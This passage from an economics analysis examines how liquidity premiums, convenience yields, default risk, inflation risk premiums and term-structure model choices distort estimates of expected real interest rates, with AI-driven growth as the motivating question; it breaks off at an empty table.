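Andreasen and colleagues' estimates for new bonds are close to the swap gap from 2005 onwards, so they conclude that other models tend to overestimate the premium. Some of the disagreement also comes from the early years, when the estimates of D'Amico and colleagues are furthest above theirs. For a ten-year TIPS in a calm market today, 20 to 40 basis points seems a more reasonable guess than 60.

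### Are TIPS cheap, or are nominal Treasuries expensive?

All these estimates compare TIPS with nominal Treasuries. If nominal Treasuries yield less than other safe loans, part of the gap reflects their special value rather than a defect of TIPS. The same problem arises with digital tokens backed by Treasuries. *Price-Discovery Admissibility in Tokenized Fixed Income* (2026) explains that the yield gap between two safe assets gives the difference between their convenience yields but not the size of either.

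The AI argument needs the real rate on a safe loan that has no such special value. Leaving aside swaps' own frictions, we can calculate it as

safe real rate = TIPS yield − gap + convenience yield on nominal Treasuries

Suppose the TIPS yield is 2% and the gap is 0.3 points. If nominal Treasuries have no convenience yield, subtracting the gap gives the safe real rate, 1.7%. If their convenience yield is 0.3 points, the safe real rate is 2%, so subtracting the gap would introduce an error. If their convenience yield is 0.5 points, the safe real rate is 2.2%, which is higher than the TIPS yield.

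In *Nominal U.S. Treasuries Embed Liquidity Premiums, Too*, Durham (2023) estimated the liquidity premium in nominal Treasuries from daily data for 1987 to 2023. The model's liquidity index combines several signs of illiquidity, including the size of pricing errors, how slowly they disappear, and the extra price of the newest ten-year note. The premium was negative on average, which suggests that investors accept a lower yield for the convenience of nominal Treasuries. Subtracting the whole TIPS gap from a TIPS yield would therefore usually overcorrect.

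In a crisis, the correction may be too small. Durham found that the liquidity premium in nominal Treasuries rose sharply in the 2008 crisis. If so, poor trading conditions were raising nominal yields too, and the gap understates how far TIPS yields were above the safe real rate. Kim and colleagues note an opposite effect on the gap, which widens when frightened investors move into nominal Treasuries, even if nothing changes in the TIPS market.

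### March 2020 and after

Between 2014 and the end of 2019, Andreasen and colleagues' estimated premium was fairly stable. Then in March 2020, as the pandemic disrupted markets, the ten-year TIPS yield jumped from just below zero to 0.39% in one day. According to BloombergQuint's *Are real yields a fake out*, this was the largest one-day rise in data going back to 1997. Forced selling in a thin market explains the jump much better than a sudden increase in investors' optimism about the next decade's growth.

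The same article attributes most of the later fall in real yields to the return of liquidity. This conclusion depends on expected inflation, expected interest rates, the inflation risk premium and the real term premium all staying the same, which seems unlikely in 2020. The return of liquidity plausibly lowered real yields, but the article doesn't show that it explains most of the fall.

The Federal Reserve publishes daily estimates from the joint model of D'Amico and colleagues and updates them monthly. The estimates ran through 29 May 2026 and cover horizons of five years, ten years, and five to ten years ahead, so they provide no liquidity correction for 20- or 30-year TIPS.

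Andreasen and colleagues included 20- and 30-year TIPS in one set of estimates, using data that end in 2013. This raised the average premium across all bonds from 34 to 55 basis points. Much of the difference comes from 2003 to 2006 and from the late 1990s, when the longest TIPS seem to have traded almost as a separate market. After 2006 the difference was generally small. Among maturities up to ten years, the correction shrinks as maturity increases, from 32 basis points for a two-year real yield to 24 for a ten-year one. So there is no strong reason to think the liquidity premium is much larger at 30 years than at ten, but this evidence is more than a decade old.

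A bond's age also affects the forward rate for years 20 to 30. In 2026, a TIPS with 20 years left is a 30-year bond that is about ten years old, while one with 30 years left is new. If investors want an extra 5 basis points of yield to hold the older bond, the forward rate will be 10 basis points too low, because its formula subtracts twice the 20-year yield. For 30-year TIPS, however, Andreasen and colleagues found that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices grows by only about 0.2 basis points of yield per year of age, compared with 1.0 for ten-year TIPS.

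### The convenience yield on government debt

Investors accept a lower yield on Treasuries than on an equally safe private loan because they can use Treasuries almost like money. The difference is called the convenience yield. To measure it, economists need the rate on a safe loan that can't be used like money. One method gets this rate from a combination of four S&P 500 options, called a box, that pays a fixed sum whatever happens to share prices. If a box that pays $1,000 in a year costs $960, it earns 4.17%. If a one-year Treasury yields 3.8%, its convenience yield is about 0.37 percentage points.

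Box rates are imperfect too. *The Year-End Toll* (2026) cites research showing that they can reflect the funding conditions of the institutions that trade options. Index options also expire within a few years, so box rates can't be used to measure the convenience yield on 30-year bonds.

The convenience yield also changes over time. It rises with the short-term interest rate, according to research by Nagel summarised in *Price-Discovery Admissibility in Tokenized Fixed Income*. When rates are high, people forgo more interest by holding cash, so they pay more for interest-bearing assets that can replace it. If AI made short-term rates jump, yields on short-term Treasuries might therefore rise less than the rate on private loans. The effect should be much weaker for a 30-year TIPS, which is a poor substitute for cash.

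### Swap spreads at long maturities

For long maturities, economists often use interest-rate swaps to measure the convenience yield. In these contracts, one side pays a fixed rate for, say, 30 years and the other pays whatever the overnight rate turns out to be. Neither side lends the other the principal, so the fixed rate doesn't reflect the convenience of owning a Treasury. The swap spread is this fixed rate minus the yield on a Treasury of the same maturity. A positive spread suggests that Treasuries have a convenience yield.

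Since the 2008 crisis, the 30-year swap spread has mostly been negative, often by several tenths of a percentage point, so the US government has usually paid more to borrow for 30 years than the fixed rate on a 30-year swap. On the face of it, investors no longer accept a lower yield for the convenience of long Treasuries and instead demand a higher one.

In principle, a bank could profit from a negative spread. If the Treasury yields 4.7% and the swap rate is 4.2%, the bank can borrow overnight to buy the Treasury, pay 4.2% on the swap, and receive the overnight rate, which covers the interest on its loan. It keeps about half a percentage point a year. But the trade takes up space on the bank's balance sheet for as long as it lasts, regulators require capital against it, and it can show large losses if the spread becomes more negative. Banks therefore do too little of it to close the spread.

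A negative spread can mean that Treasury yields are too high, because investors demand extra yield to hold a large supply of long bonds. It can also mean that swap rates are too low. Pension funds use swaps to lock in long-term rates without spending cash on bonds, and their demand pushes the fixed rate down. The true safe rate is probably somewhere between the swap rate and the Treasury yield.

Subtracting the inflation swap rate from the ordinary swap rate gives a real rate that involves no government bonds. Its relation to the TIPS yield is

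TIPS yield − real swap rate = TIPS–Treasury gap − swap spread

With a gap of 0.3 points and a swap spread of −0.5 points, the TIPS yield is 0.8 points above the real swap rate. The poor liquidity of TIPS and weak demand for long Treasuries both raise the TIPS yield. At shorter maturities, Treasuries are more convenient to own, which lowers the yield and tends to offset the effect of poor liquidity.

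### Default and changes to indexation

Investors want a higher yield if they think the US government might not pay in full. A credit default swap is insurance against such a default. Dittmar and colleagues report that the annual price of five-year insurance rose to about 100 basis points in 2009 and then stayed between 20 and 40. These prices probably overstate the default risk, because few of these contracts trade and most pay out in euros, which adds a currency premium.

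In the simplest version of their model, default risk adds approximately this much to a TIPS yield:

probability of default per year × share of value lost × relative value of money in a default

The last term is the value investors place on a unit of consumption if the government defaults, relative to its value if the government doesn't. If the yearly probability of default is 0.3%, the loss is 40% and the relative value is 2, the result is 24 basis points.

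Dittmar and colleagues argue that default risk also helps to explain the gap between TIPS and Treasury yields. Suppose default risk adds 24 basis points to TIPS yields, and a default would make consumer prices jump by 20%. The money that owners of nominal bonds lost would then buy less, so default risk would add only 24/1.2 = 20 basis points to nominal yields, leaving a gap of just 4. To get close to the average gap of 30 to 36 basis points, TIPS owners would have to lose about 80% in a default, twice as much as owners of nominal bonds. That would be surprising, because the two kinds of bond rank equally in a default.

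The government can't easily use inflation to reduce what it owes on TIPS, because printing money to repay some of them would raise prices and so increase the amount due on the rest. It could refuse to pay the inflation adjustment, but this would probably count as a default under contracts that insure against default. More subtly, it could switch to a price index that rises more slowly. If investors see a 20% chance of a switch to an index that rises 0.25 points a year more slowly, they will want about 5 basis points of extra yield.

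News about AI could change default risk too, for example if faster growth made the debt easier to repay.

### The likely bias at 10 and 30 years

In calm markets, the liquidity premium on a ten-year TIPS is plausibly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. If the convenience yield on nominal Treasuries is between zero and 0.4 points, the TIPS yield could be anywhere from 0.2 points too low to 0.4 points too high. The best guess is that it is slightly too high. In a crisis, it can be more than two points too high.

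At 30 years, the bias is more clearly upwards. If the liquidity premium is 0.2 to 0.5 points and the convenience yield is between zero and −0.5, the TIPS yield is 0.2 to 1.0 points too high. This estimate already includes default risk, which raises the Treasury yields used to calculate the swap spread. The 30-year real yield of 2.75% in March 2026 would correspond to a safe real rate of 1.75% to 2.55%, which still includes the real term premium and the convexity effect.

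The difference in distortions between maturities matters most for forward rates. If the ten-year yield is 0.1 points too high and the 30-year yield is 0.6 points too high, the forward rate for years 10 to 30 is (30 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.1)/20, or 0.85 points, too high. With curvature of 1, someone who ignored these distortions would overestimate the growth investors expected in every year from 2036 to 2056 by 0.85 points.

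## Can nominal bonds be used where indexed bonds are missing?

Indexed yields do not exist for most countries or for most of history. TIPS date only from 1997, and many governments have never sold an indexed bond. Chow and colleagues had indexed yields for only 14 countries. To estimate real rates for other countries or earlier decades, researchers have to start with nominal bond yields and subtract the inflation that investors expected.

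### Subtracting a forecast or a swap rate

Kim and colleagues split a nominal yield into three parts:

> Nominal yield = real yield + expected inflation + inflation risk premium

The inflation risk premium is the extra yield that investors require on nominal bonds for bearing uncertainty about inflation. Even if we could perfectly remove this premium and expected inflation from a nominal yield, the remaining real yield would still contain the real term premium and the convexity effect, so the problems described in earlier sections would remain.

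One method is to subtract a survey forecast of inflation from the nominal yield. This leaves the whole inflation risk premium in the estimated real rate, along with any difference between the survey forecast and the inflation that bond investors expect.

The other method subtracts the fixed rate on an inflation swap from the nominal Treasury yield. The party receiving the fixed rate pays actual inflation and wants compensation for that risk, so the swap rate also contains the inflation risk premium, and the subtraction cancels it. The result is the real yield on a nominal Treasury, including its convenience yield, plus or minus any distortion in the swap market.

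We can compare the two methods with TIPS using figures for the first quarter of 2026. Ten-year breakeven inflation, the nominal yield minus the TIPS yield, averaged 2.32%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *10-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate*. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, the median forecaster expected consumer prices to rise by 2.30% a year over ten years (YCharts' *Median Forecasts for CPI Inflation Over 10 Years* reproduces the series). We estimate the swap rate at 2.62% by adding its usual gap of about 0.3 percentage points over breakeven inflation. The nominal yield in the table is assumed to be 4.20%, and changing it would move all three results by the same amount.

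| Method | Calculation | Result | What the result contains besides the average expected real short rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS yield | 4.20 − 2.32 | 1.88% | Real term premium, TIPS liquidity premium, convexity effect, convenience yield |
| Nominal yield minus survey forecast | 4.20 − 2.30 | 1.90% | Real term premium, inflation risk premium, survey error, convexity effect, convenience yield |
| Nominal yield minus swap rate | 4.20 − 2.62 | 1.58% | Real term premium, swap-market distortions, convexity effect, convenience yield |

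The survey method and the TIPS yield agree almost exactly, but this doesn't show that either is accurate. Breakeven inflation equals expected inflation plus the inflation risk premium minus the TIPS liquidity premium. If forecasters and investors agreed about inflation, the two premiums must have been nearly equal. With a liquidity premium of 0.2 to 0.4 points, the inflation risk premium was about the same, and both methods overstated the real yield in nominal Treasuries by that amount.

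The St. Louis Fed takes breakeven inflation to be the inflation that market participants expect on average over the next ten years, but it also includes premiums, so it may differ from expected inflation. Breakeven inflation was 2.27% in mid-August 2026, on the St. Louis Fed's weekly figures. Expected inflation could have been 2.27% if the premiums offset each other, or 2.0% or 2.5% if they didn't.

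Breakeven inflation also moves in ways that changes in expected inflation seem unlikely to explain. Kim and colleagues found that since 1999, weekly changes in breakeven inflation for the period from five to ten years ahead have had a correlation of 0.18 with changes in the oil price. The correlation was 0.36 in weeks when the stock market's expected volatility moved sharply. Investors should learn very little about inflation between 2031 and 2036 from an oil price rise this week. A change in their appetite for risk could move both oil prices and the premiums in breakeven inflation, which would explain why the correlation is higher when expected volatility moves sharply.

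### Why the inflation risk premium can be negative

A nominal bond loses purchasing power when inflation is unexpectedly high. This loss matters more to the bond's owner if it comes when other things are also going badly.

Inflation can be added to the earlier example with two equally likely years, in which a claim to one unit of consumption costs 0.54 if it pays in the bad year and 0.44 if it pays in the good one. If prices rise by 4% in the bad year and stay flat in the good one, a bond that pays one dollar is worth 0.54/1.04 + 0.44 = 0.959 today, a nominal yield of 4.25%. If the 4% inflation comes in the good year instead, the bond is worth 0.963 and yields 3.83%. Expected inflation is 2% and the real rate is 2.04% in both cases. Investors who valued consumption equally in both years would accept a yield of 4.04% in either case, so the inflation risk premium is +0.21 points in the first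 case and −0.21 in the second.

Subtracting a perfectly accurate inflation forecast of 2% would therefore give a real rate of 2.25% in one economy and 1.83% in the other, although the true real rate is the same in both.

Economists generally think the inflation risk premium was positive and large in the 1970s and 1980s, when investors worried about stagflation, meaning high inflation with weak growth. In more recent decades, investors came to associate weak growth with low inflation. Nominal bonds then hold their value in bad times, and Kim and colleagues think the premium fell to low or even negative levels.

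### How large is it?

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2006), in *The Term Structure of Real Rates and Expected Inflation*, tried to separate real rates from inflation for the decades before TIPS, using only nominal yields and consumer prices from 1952 to 2004. At each maturity, they had to estimate both the real yield and the inflation risk premium from a single nominal yield. They used a term-structure model with three factors, one of which is inflation. The model also lets the economy switch between four regimes, which differ in how high and how volatile real rates and inflation are. It assumes that no combination of bonds offers a riskless profit, which ties long yields to the behaviour of short yields and inflation and so determines how the premium varies. This condition doesn't determine the average level of real rates, so they also assumed that the inflation risk premium on a three-month bond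 is zero.

From that starting point, the inflation risk premium rises with maturity and averages about 1.15 points at five years. The estimated real yield curve is almost flat, at around 1.3%, so the premium accounts for nearly all of the usual upward slope in nominal yields. If the true three-month premium was 0.2 points rather than zero, the model's real rates are about 0.2 points too high at every maturity.

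The five-year premium also varied widely. It peaked at 2.04 points around the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation in the early 1980s, dropped to 0.38 in 1993, rose to 1.37 during 1994, and fell to 0.15 after the 2001 recession, when people feared deflation. A fixed correction of 1.15 points would have been about a point too large after that recession.

These numbers depend heavily on the model. Campbell and Viceira, whose model has no regime changes, put the ten-year premium at about 0.42 points, according to Ang and colleagues, whose own five-year estimate is more than twice that. When Ang and colleagues fitted a similar single-regime model, five-year real yields came out 0.4 points higher on average and nearly twice as volatile. The estimated premium is also very sensitive to how long bursts of inflation last, which is hard to measure for the same reason that the persistence of interest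 rates is hard to measure.

Models that include TIPS or surveys use more information. The version of D'Amico, Kim and Wei's joint model that runs from 1983 divides breakeven inflation, both over ten years and for five to ten years ahead, into expected inflation and the two premiums. At both horizons, breakeven inflation moves much more than expected inflation. Subtracting a stable inflation forecast from nominal yields would therefore make many changes in the inflation risk premium look like changes in real rates. Estimates of expected inflation also differ across models. In 2019, those for five to ten years ahead ranged from 2.0% to 2.4%.

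Recent work suggests that the premium hasn't grown much since then, despite the inflation of 2021 to 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Why Have Far-Forward Nominal Treasury Rates Increased So Much* (February 2026) examines the nominal forward rate nine to ten years ahead, which consists of expected inflation, compensation for inflation risk, the expected real short rate, and compensation for real-rate risk. It argues that the first three have risen little, so the fourth must explain the increase.

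That argument works by elimination, so it depends on accurate measures of the three components that supposedly did not change. The measures of expected real short rates include a survey, a statistical trend and a model based on economic growth. If bond investors had begun to expect high real rates in the 2030s because of AI, and none of these measures had detected it, the method would have attributed the rise to the real risk premium. The conclusion about inflation risk is easier to accept because it fits the 0.2 to 0.4 points implied by breakeven inflation and the survey in early 2026.

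For longer horizons, model estimates are almost the only source for expected inflation. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Expectations* provides monthly estimates for every horizon from one to thirty years, together with real rates and risk premiums, going back to 1982. These are useful when no survey reaches far enough, but they come from another model, so they are not an independent check.

Like the other premiums, an inflation risk premium that grows with maturity distorts forward rates more than yields. A premium of 0.3 percentage points in the ten-year yield and 0.5 in the thirty-year yield would add 0.6 points to the forward rate for years 10 to 30. A researcher who used nominal bonds and a survey forecast of inflation would count all 0.6 points as expected real interest.

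### Real rates for 89 countries

Chow and colleagues use indexed yields for their 14 countries with indexed bonds, which range from Germany and Japan to Brazil and South Africa. For a wider group of 89 countries, they subtract the ten-year inflation forecast from the ten-year nominal yield. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. It published the surveys twice a year before 2014 and has published them quarterly since.

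Using forecasts instead of past inflation helps most in countries that have just brought high inflation under control, because last year's inflation rate would be a very poor guide to the next ten years.

They then correct both sets of rates for the risk that the government won't pay. For 62 countries, they have the price of ten-year insurance against default. They assume that bondholders would recover 60% of their money, and calculate

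probability of default within *T* years = 1 − e^(−*ST*/(1 − *R*))

where *S* is the yearly price of the insurance and *R* the share recovered. They convert this to a yearly probability and subtract it from the interest rate.

As the November 2023 paper describes it, this step removes too much. If the insurance costs 1% a year, the formula gives a 22% chance of default within ten years, or at least 2.2% a year. But a bondholder who expects to recover 60% loses only 40% in a default, so the extra yield needed to cover the risk is about 1%, the price of the insurance. The correction is therefore more than twice as large as it should be. Chow and colleagues also tried subtracting the insurance price directly, which is the better approach, though they present it as the cruder one. They report that their results kept the same direction and remained significant.

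The method does not correct for the inflation risk premium, although they acknowledge that inflation risk is a bigger part of interest rates in emerging markets. The two errors work in opposite directions. For a country with a nominal yield of 8%, an inflation forecast of 4%, default insurance at 1% and an inflation risk premium of 1 point, the true real rate is 2% and the method gives 1.8%. If the insurance cost 0.2% and the nominal yield were 7.2%, the true rate would still be 2%, but the method would give 2.7%.

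The insurance is also in dollars, while most of the bonds presumably pay in local currency. A government that can print its own currency may prefer inflation to default, so the dollar price can fail to reflect the risk that worries local bondholders most. Chow and colleagues note this mismatch. They also drop observations in which the measured real rate changed by more than 3 percentage points between surveys, a sign of how noisy some of the series are.

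Comparing changes within a country removes any error that stays constant, which is roughly why they prefer changes to levels. But it doesn't remove a premium that shrinks over time. If a country brings inflation under control and its inflation risk premium falls from 3 points to 1, the measured real rate drops by 2 points even if the true rate never moved. Many emerging economies have brought inflation under control over the past 30 years, so this error is probably common.

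This method seems accurate enough to test whether real rates tend to move with another variable across a large sample, but not to measure the real rate that investors in a particular country expect. It also can't measure expected rates for the 2040s, because both the bonds and the forecasts stop at ten years.

### What if AI changes inflation?

Ten-year inflation forecasts hardly move. The median US forecast in early 2026 was 2.30%, the same as a year earlier. This is roughly what one would forecast by assuming that the Federal Reserve meets its 2% target, because the target refers to a different price index, which usually rises about 0.3 points a year more slowly than the CPI. That forecast is sensible in ordinary times, but if bond investors expect AI to change inflation and forecasters don't, the survey method's estimate of the real rate will be wrong by the full difference between their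 inflation expectations. With a nominal yield of 4.2% and no premiums, the method gives a real rate of 1.9%. The real rate investors expected would be 3.2% if they expected inflation of 1%, and 0.9% if they expected 3.3%.

AI could lower inflation by letting firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, so that costs and then prices rise more slowly. State Street, an asset manager, considers the potential for productivity gains well established but their lasting size across the whole economy unsettled. It cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, and Danish payroll data in which two years of ChatGPT had no visible effect on earnings or hours. Both involve AI systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so they provide little evidence against disinflation in the 2030s. Still, *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis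 Fed article from August, describes AI disinflation as possible but not yet evident.

AI could raise inflation by increasing spending. Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology firms for the first time invested more than they earned from operations. For now, AI is using up resources faster than it generates returns. Horwich adds that people who have grown richer from AI are spending more, and that AI is pushing up some prices directly. Weaker housing investment is currently offsetting the effect of data centres on interest rates. Investment demand also raises the real rate, so a higher nominal yield in an AI boom could reflect higher expected inflation or a higher real rate. If the survey forecast of inflation stays at 2.3%, subtracting it from the nominal yield attributes the whole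 increase to the real rate.

Both views can be right if the spending comes first and the productivity later. The distortion to distant rates depends on how long the effect on inflation lasts. If AI left prices 10% lower in 2036 than forecasters expect, and inflation then returned to normal, average inflation would be about 1 point a year lower over ten years and 0.35 points lower over thirty. The forward rate for years 10 to 30 wouldn't be affected. It would be distorted only if investors expected different inflation in the 2040s, which depends largely on what central banks will aim for, and their aims could change. The Mercatus Center interview with Halperin discusses the possibility that inflation targets work badly when productivity grows fast, as well as George Selgin's *Less Than Zero*, which argues for letting prices fall in such periods.

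AI could also change the sign of the inflation risk premium. If it brings fast growth and falling prices, nominal bonds gain purchasing power when their owners are getting richer anyway, so investors will want a higher yield to hold them. If it brings fast growth and rising prices, the bonds do relatively well when growth disappoints, so investors will accept a lower yield. Bond owners who lose their jobs to AI would have the opposite preferences. Under the survey method, either change in the premium would look like a change in real rates, even if every inflation forecast were correct.

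Inflation swaps avoid much of this problem, because investors' beliefs about AI and inflation should affect both the swap rate and the nominal yield. But these swaps trade actively in only a few currencies, mostly those whose governments already sell indexed bonds.

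## How far can the model estimates be trusted?

A term-structure model divides a change in a forward rate between the expected real short rate and the premium. The split depends on how long changes in short rates last, which the historical record is too short to measure well.

Yearly persistence is the share of a shock that remains after a year. If it is 0.90, a one-point rise in the real short rate leaves 0.12 points after 20 years (0.90²⁰ = 0.12). If it is 0.98, 0.67 points remain. Suppose the real short rate rises by one point and the forward rate 20 years ahead rises by 0.67 points. A model with a persistence of 0.98 attributes the whole rise in the forward rate to higher expected rates, while a model with 0.90 attributes only 0.12 points to expected rates and the other 0.55 to the premium.

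TIPS yields from 1999 to 2026 don't provide enough data to distinguish these two values reliably. An estimate of 0.90 from this sample has a standard error of about 0.08, so 0.98 is well within the usual margin of error. The estimate is also likely too low because of the short-sample bias described earlier. If the true value were 0.98, a typical estimate would be roughly 0.84.

Persistence also makes the long-run average hard to measure, and model forecasts for the 2050s depend almost entirely on that average. If a typical yearly shock moves the real short rate by half a percentage point and persistence is 0.90, the average rate over 27 years will typically differ from the true long-run average by about 0.8 points. If persistence is 0.98, the typical error rises to about 2.3 points.

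### Duffee's test with 45 years of data

Using nominal bonds gives a longer sample, but it doesn't solve the problem. Duffee (2013), in *Expected inflation and other determinants of Treasury yields*, used quarterly nominal yields and survey forecasts of inflation from late 1968 to 2013. An unexpected change in a nominal yield is the sum of news about average real short rates over the bond's life, news about average inflation over the same period, and a change in the term premium. Duffee estimated how much each part contributes to the variance of these changes. He placed no restrictions on how premiums can behave, unlike many other models, because a wrong restriction would distort the estimates.

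For a ten-year bond, news about inflation accounts for an estimated 19% of the variance, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 35%. The estimate for news about real rates is almost the same, 18%, but its interval runs from 5% to 226%. For the term premium, the estimate is 33% and the interval runs from 15% to 160%. The rest of the variance comes from these components moving together. A share can exceed 100% if changes in expected real rates and in the premium usually offset each other.

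These intervals are huge because the data fit two explanations of how yields respond to a change in the real short rate. In Duffee's model, a typical quarterly shock raises that rate by 0.91 points and the five-year yield by a little less than half a point. According to the best estimates, the shock fades quickly, so higher expected real rates explain only part of the rise in the yield, and the premium must have risen by about 0.2 points. But the data also allow for shocks that fade very slowly, in which case the premium needn't have changed at all. Investors would then have expected shocks to last, and been surprised by how soon the shocks of those decades faded. Duffee finds too little information in the sample to reject either explanation.

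The estimates are also unstable. For 1968 to 1987, news about real rates accounts for 9% of the variance in the ten-year yield. For 1987 to 2013, it accounts for 40% in a model with three factors and 80% in a model with four.

With TIPS, researchers don't need to separate real rates from inflation, but they still need to know how long real-rate shocks last. TIPS provide fewer years of evidence on this than Duffee had.

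### Correcting for short samples

Economists know which way the bias in estimated persistence goes, so they can try to correct it. Bauer, Rudebusch and Wu (2011), in *Correcting Estimation Bias in Dynamic Term Structure Models*, do this by simulation. They choose trial values for the equation that governs the factors, generate many artificial samples as long as the real one, and estimate the equation on each. If the average estimate shows less persistence than the estimate from real data, they raise the trial persistence and repeat. They stop when the two match and use the trial values as the corrected estimate.

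In ordinary estimates from US nominal yields for 1990 to 2007, half of a shock to the general level of interest rates fades within two years. After the correction, this takes about 22 years, or 11 if the correction matches the median of the simulated estimates instead of the mean. The correction also makes expected short rates four years ahead three to four times as volatile. The typical error in fitting yields stays at about 6 basis points.

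The correction can reverse a model's explanation of why rates fell. Bauer, Rudebusch and Wu (2013), in *Comment on "Term Premia and Inflation Uncertainty"*, re-estimated a model that Jonathan Wright had published for ten countries. In the United States, the nominal forward rate for five to ten years ahead fell by 3.9 percentage points between 1990–91 and 2008–09. In the uncorrected estimates, the term premium fell by 3.5 points and expected short rates fell by 0.4. In the corrected estimates, expected short rates fell by 4.4 points and the term premium rose by 0.5.

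Both versions of the model give results that are hard to believe. Over the same period, professional forecasters lowered their long-run inflation forecasts by 1.7 percentage points. The uncorrected model therefore implies that investors raised their forecasts of real short rates by about 1.3 points while interest rates were generally falling. The corrected model implies that investors lowered those forecasts by about 2.7 points, although forecasts of long-run growth had risen slightly.

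Bauer and colleagues accept that their correction probably goes too far for the United States and that the truth lies between the corrected and uncorrected estimates. Their method subtracts the average bias, but the bias in any one sample can be larger or smaller. The correction can also imply that shocks grow over time instead of fading, in which case Bauer and colleagues scale it back until the model is stable. They had to do this for the United States, and the resulting model is barely stable. A shock to its slowest-moving component would take more than 300 years to fade by half.

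Wright (2014), in *Term Premia and Inflation Uncertainty*, replied that models of this kind give quite imprecise estimates of future short rates, and that the corrected estimates look less plausible than the originals when compared with surveys. Bauer and colleagues agree about the imprecision, and the differences between their corrected and uncorrected estimates are always smaller than the width of the confidence intervals. The case for some correction is strong because the bias follows from the statistical method, but a single short sample can't show how large the correction should be.

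### Adding survey forecasts

Kim and Orphanides argue for adding survey forecasts to the data instead of correcting the estimates for bias. A bias correction starts from an ordinary estimate, which they point out may itself be arbitrary. With data from 1990 to 2003, they found several sets of parameter values that fit almost equally well but had quite different economic implications. Two researchers using the same model and data could therefore reach different conclusions, even after both corrected for bias.

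Kim and Orphanides's evidence that the surveys are informative comes from short horizons. Over the same years, the typical error in Blue Chip forecasts of the three-month bill rate six months ahead was 0.79 percentage points. Assuming no change in the rate gave an error of 0.85 points, and using the forward rate as a forecast gave 0.99. On average, the forecasters expected the bill rate to rise by 0.08 points, but it fell by 0.25. Kim and Orphanides consider this an advantage of the surveys, because investors at the time probably didn't foresee the full fall either, whereas a model estimated afterwards on the same years treats much of it as expected.

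Using surveys makes a large difference to a model's estimates. The Federal Reserve publishes two well-known estimates of the ten-year nominal term premium, one from Kim and Wright's model, which uses surveys, and one from Adrian, Crump and Moench's, which doesn't. To find out why they differ, Li, Meldrum and Rodriguez (2017), in *Robustness of long-maturity term premium estimates*, estimated several versions of each model, changing the number of factors, the statistical method and the sample period. Adding surveys to Adrian, Crump and Moench's model made its premium almost identical to the one from Kim and Wright's. The number of factors and the statistical method mattered much less. The sample period mattered a lot in versions without surveys, but little in versions with them.

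Models that use surveys attribute more of the movement in yields to expected rates, and less to premiums, than models that don't. The two published premiums sometimes have opposite signs, but they tend to move in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.7 between their monthly changes.

Some economists have hoped to get the same stability without surveys, by restricting how investors' compensation for risk can vary. If this compensation were constant, for example, economists could estimate the persistence from bond prices alone. *Expectations, risk premia and information spanning in dynamic term structure model estimation*, a Bank of England paper, finds that such restrictions don't reliably produce stable and sensible expectations, whereas surveys do. Bauer and colleagues also found about as much bias in a model with such restrictions as in one without.

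A stable estimate can still be wrong if the survey answers behind it don't match the expectations of bond investors. Li and colleagues list several reasons why they might not. The survey average gives every forecaster equal weight, but market prices depend on the investors who are actually trading. Forecasters may also report something other than the probability-weighted average, such as the most likely outcome. This would matter a lot for AI. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a 12% real short rate and an 80% chance of 1.5%, the average is 3.6%, but a forecaster who reports the most likely outcome will answer 1.5%. A model that relied on such answers would treat the missing 2.1 percentage points as a premium.

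There is also evidence that surveys don't always improve a model's forecasts. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Christensen and Rudebusch in which the Kim–Wright model, which uses surveys, predicted interest rates less accurately than a model based only on yields. In that study, even the Kim–Wright model had short rates returning to their average too quickly.

### A long-run average that moves

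All the methods above assume that short rates eventually return to a fixed average. If that average has fallen, these models will keep predicting a return to the old level and will attribute much of the fall in long yields to lower premiums. In *Interest Rates Under Falling Stars*, Bauer and Rudebusch (2019) therefore let the long-run levels of inflation and the real short rate change over time. They find that these changes are crucial for understanding Treasury yields and predicting bond returns, and they report more plausible estimates of the term premium.

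In a simple version of this idea, the long-run level *r** follows a random walk, and the gap between the real short rate *r* and *r** fades with a yearly persistence of *φ*. The expected real short rate in *n* years is then

E[*r*(*n*)] = *r** + *φ*ⁿ(*r* − *r**)

If *r* and *r** both fall by one point, the expected rate falls by one point at every horizon, even if *φ* is only 0.90. A model with the same persistence but a fixed average would lower the expected rate 20 years ahead by only 0.12 points. If the forward rate also fell by one point, the model would attribute the other 0.88 points to the premium.

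We compare the approaches using the fall in the US forward rate between 1990–91 and 2008–09. According to Bauer and colleagues, long-run Blue Chip forecasts of inflation and of nominal short rates fell by similar amounts, so forecasters' expected real rate hardly changed. If both forecasts fell by 1.7 points, the figure for inflation, the premium fell by 2.2 points. For the moving average, we assume that long-run inflation fell by 1.7 points and the long-run real rate by one point. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations, not published model estimates.

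| Method | Change in expected nominal short rate | Change in premium | Implied change in expected real short rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average, no correction | −0.4 points | −3.5 points | +1.3 points |
| Fixed average, corrected for bias | −4.4 points | +0.5 points | −2.7 points |
| Survey forecasts | −1.7 points | −2.2 points | 0 |
| Moving average, if the long-run real rate fell by one point | −2.7 points | −1.2 points | −1.0 points |

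The estimated change in the premium varies by four percentage points across the rows, although the fall in the forward rate is the same in each. The two bottom rows seem the most believable, but they depend on outside estimates of long-run inflation and real rates. Using a moving average avoids assuming that rates return to a fixed level, but researchers still have to work out which changes in real rates are permanent. Duffee cites a review by Neely and Rapach, who found it hard to distinguish long-lasting shocks to real rates from occasional shifts in their average.

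Survey-based estimates also disagree about how the long-run real rate has moved. Crump, Eusepi and Moench find that expected future real rates stayed around 2% for three decades, and that lower expected inflation and lower premiums explain most of the long fall in US yields. But the measure of r* that Christensen and Rudebusch calculate from the Blue Chip survey fell by just over two percentage points before the pandemic. The two estimates cover different periods and are constructed differently.

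### Four estimates of r* since 2020

Current models still give different estimates of the real short rate expected five to ten years ahead. The four daily r* estimates that Christensen and Rudebusch compare typically span about one percentage point, but all four fell before the pandemic and have risen since.

The table gives each estimate's rise from its lowest point to 30 September 2025. The last column gives its approximate change since the start of 2020, calculated from the average daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report.

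| Model | Lowest point | Rise from lowest point | Approximate rise since January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
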